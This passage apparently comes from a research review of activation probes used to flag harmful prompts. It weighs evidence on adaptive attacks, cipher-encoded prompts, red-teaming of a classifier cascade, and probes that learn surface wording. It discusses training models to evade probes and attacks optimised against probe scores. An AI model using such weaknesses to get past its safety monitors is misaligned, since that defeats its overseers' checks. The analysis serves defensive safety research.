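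Youstra et al. note that they didn't test adaptive attacks. He et al. describe their evaluation as using a "largely static threat model", but conclude that the probe is robust to "adaptive obfuscation". The first description is more accurate, since they chose the five ciphers for variety and not because any of them lowered the probe's score.

*Trojan-Speak* reports that several attempts to train a model to evade its probes barely reduced detection. This is encouraging, but only one team made these attempts, and a more determined attacker might still succeed. Other research has shown that attackers who optimise against probes can defeat them.

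The red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers++ is the best evidence on adaptive attacks, although red-teamers attacked the whole system and not the probe alone. An exchange that the probe doesn't escalate presumably goes through, so a reliable way to keep the probe's score low would have defeated the cascade. Red-teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability, so they evidently didn't find an easy way to keep the score low and still get useful answers to most of the questions.

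The probe had a lenient threshold because it only had to escalate exchanges to a second stage. The red-teaming result therefore doesn't show how well the probe would resist attacks if it had to refuse exchanges by itself at a much stricter threshold. The red-teamers also worked through an API and presumably couldn't see the probe's scores, so it would have been harder for them to improve an attack gradually. Cunningham and colleagues could separate the two stages' contributions by reporting how the probe scored each attack that got at least some useful answers.

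### Harm or surface patterns?

A probe can do well on a test by learning features that happen to differ between the harmful and harmless examples. *False Sense of Security* trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, on the same datasets as its probes, and the classifier was usually more than 95% accurate. When word counts can separate a dataset this well, a probe's accuracy on it can't show whether the probe has learned anything deeper.

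The probes did badly on cleaned prompts, which the researchers made by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt and keep its structure. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. When GPT-4o also rephrased the cleaned AdvBench prompts, the accuracy of a probe on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 20.6% to 96.0%, apparently because the probe had learned AdvBench's typical phrasing. In a separate test, probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

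These results show what probes learn from poorly matched training data, but they don't rule out that activations contain better information. The harmless training examples came from general instruction datasets, so nothing in the training data taught the probe to distinguish AdvBench's phrasing from its harmful content. He and colleagues matched the data for their chemistry probes more closely, generating one harmful request and one harmless request on a related topic for each combination of rule, type of user and situation. Their probes still had trouble with conversations full of technical terms, so matching helps but may not be enough.

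Some of the failures in *False Sense of Security* may also come from the threshold. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B was 99.4% accurate on data like its training set but caught only 7.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, another public collection. The study reports accuracy at a fixed threshold, so the probe may still have ranked many of the prompts it missed above harmless ones.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), by researchers at the security company Zenity, tested probes on 13 public datasets, leaving each one out of training in turn. On Llama-3.1-8B, its ordinary probe had an AUROC of about 81% on HarmBench without training on it. The difference from the earlier result may come partly from the larger and more varied training set and partly from the use of AUROC instead of accuracy.

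They then added a short instruction after each prompt and read the activations at the end of that instruction, much like the suffix probe described earlier. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, over the nine datasets that contain malicious prompts.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
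| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| An instruction to classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| An instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking Llama and Gemma for a classification helped even when the labels meant nothing. David and Fomin argue that this answers the objection about trigger words, since the A/B instruction contains no vocabulary related to attacks. But it shows only that the improvement doesn't depend on the words in the instruction. The probe still learned from malicious prompts and could have relied on trigger words in those. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects real harmfulness. The classification format alone doesn't explain the improvement either, because asking Llama to classify prompts by length lowered the average AUROC by 1.6 points.

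The cipher experiments rule out the simplest surface explanation, that the probes only count English words in the prompt. A message written in number codes contains almost none, so a word-counting classifier couldn't match the high AUROCs that plaintext-trained probes reached on ciphers. Those probes must have used something the model had decoded, whether that was the harmful intent or a few trigger words.

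The scores above 50% on ciphers that Llama-3.1-8B hadn't learned suggest that probes also pick up differences unrelated to meaning. *Trojan-Speak* reports AUROCs between 27% and 46% before cipher training and describes them as random. But an AUROC of 27% means that the harmless message scored higher than the harmful one in 73% of pairs. Unless the test set was very small, the probe was responding to a real difference between harmful and harmless messages, but ranking them in the wrong order.

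For a stricter test, researchers could encode the cleaned prompts about a bomb and about bread in the same cipher, then give both to a model that can decode it. The two messages would have nearly the same length and phrasing, so a probe that consistently scored the bomb question higher would have to be using the decoded content.
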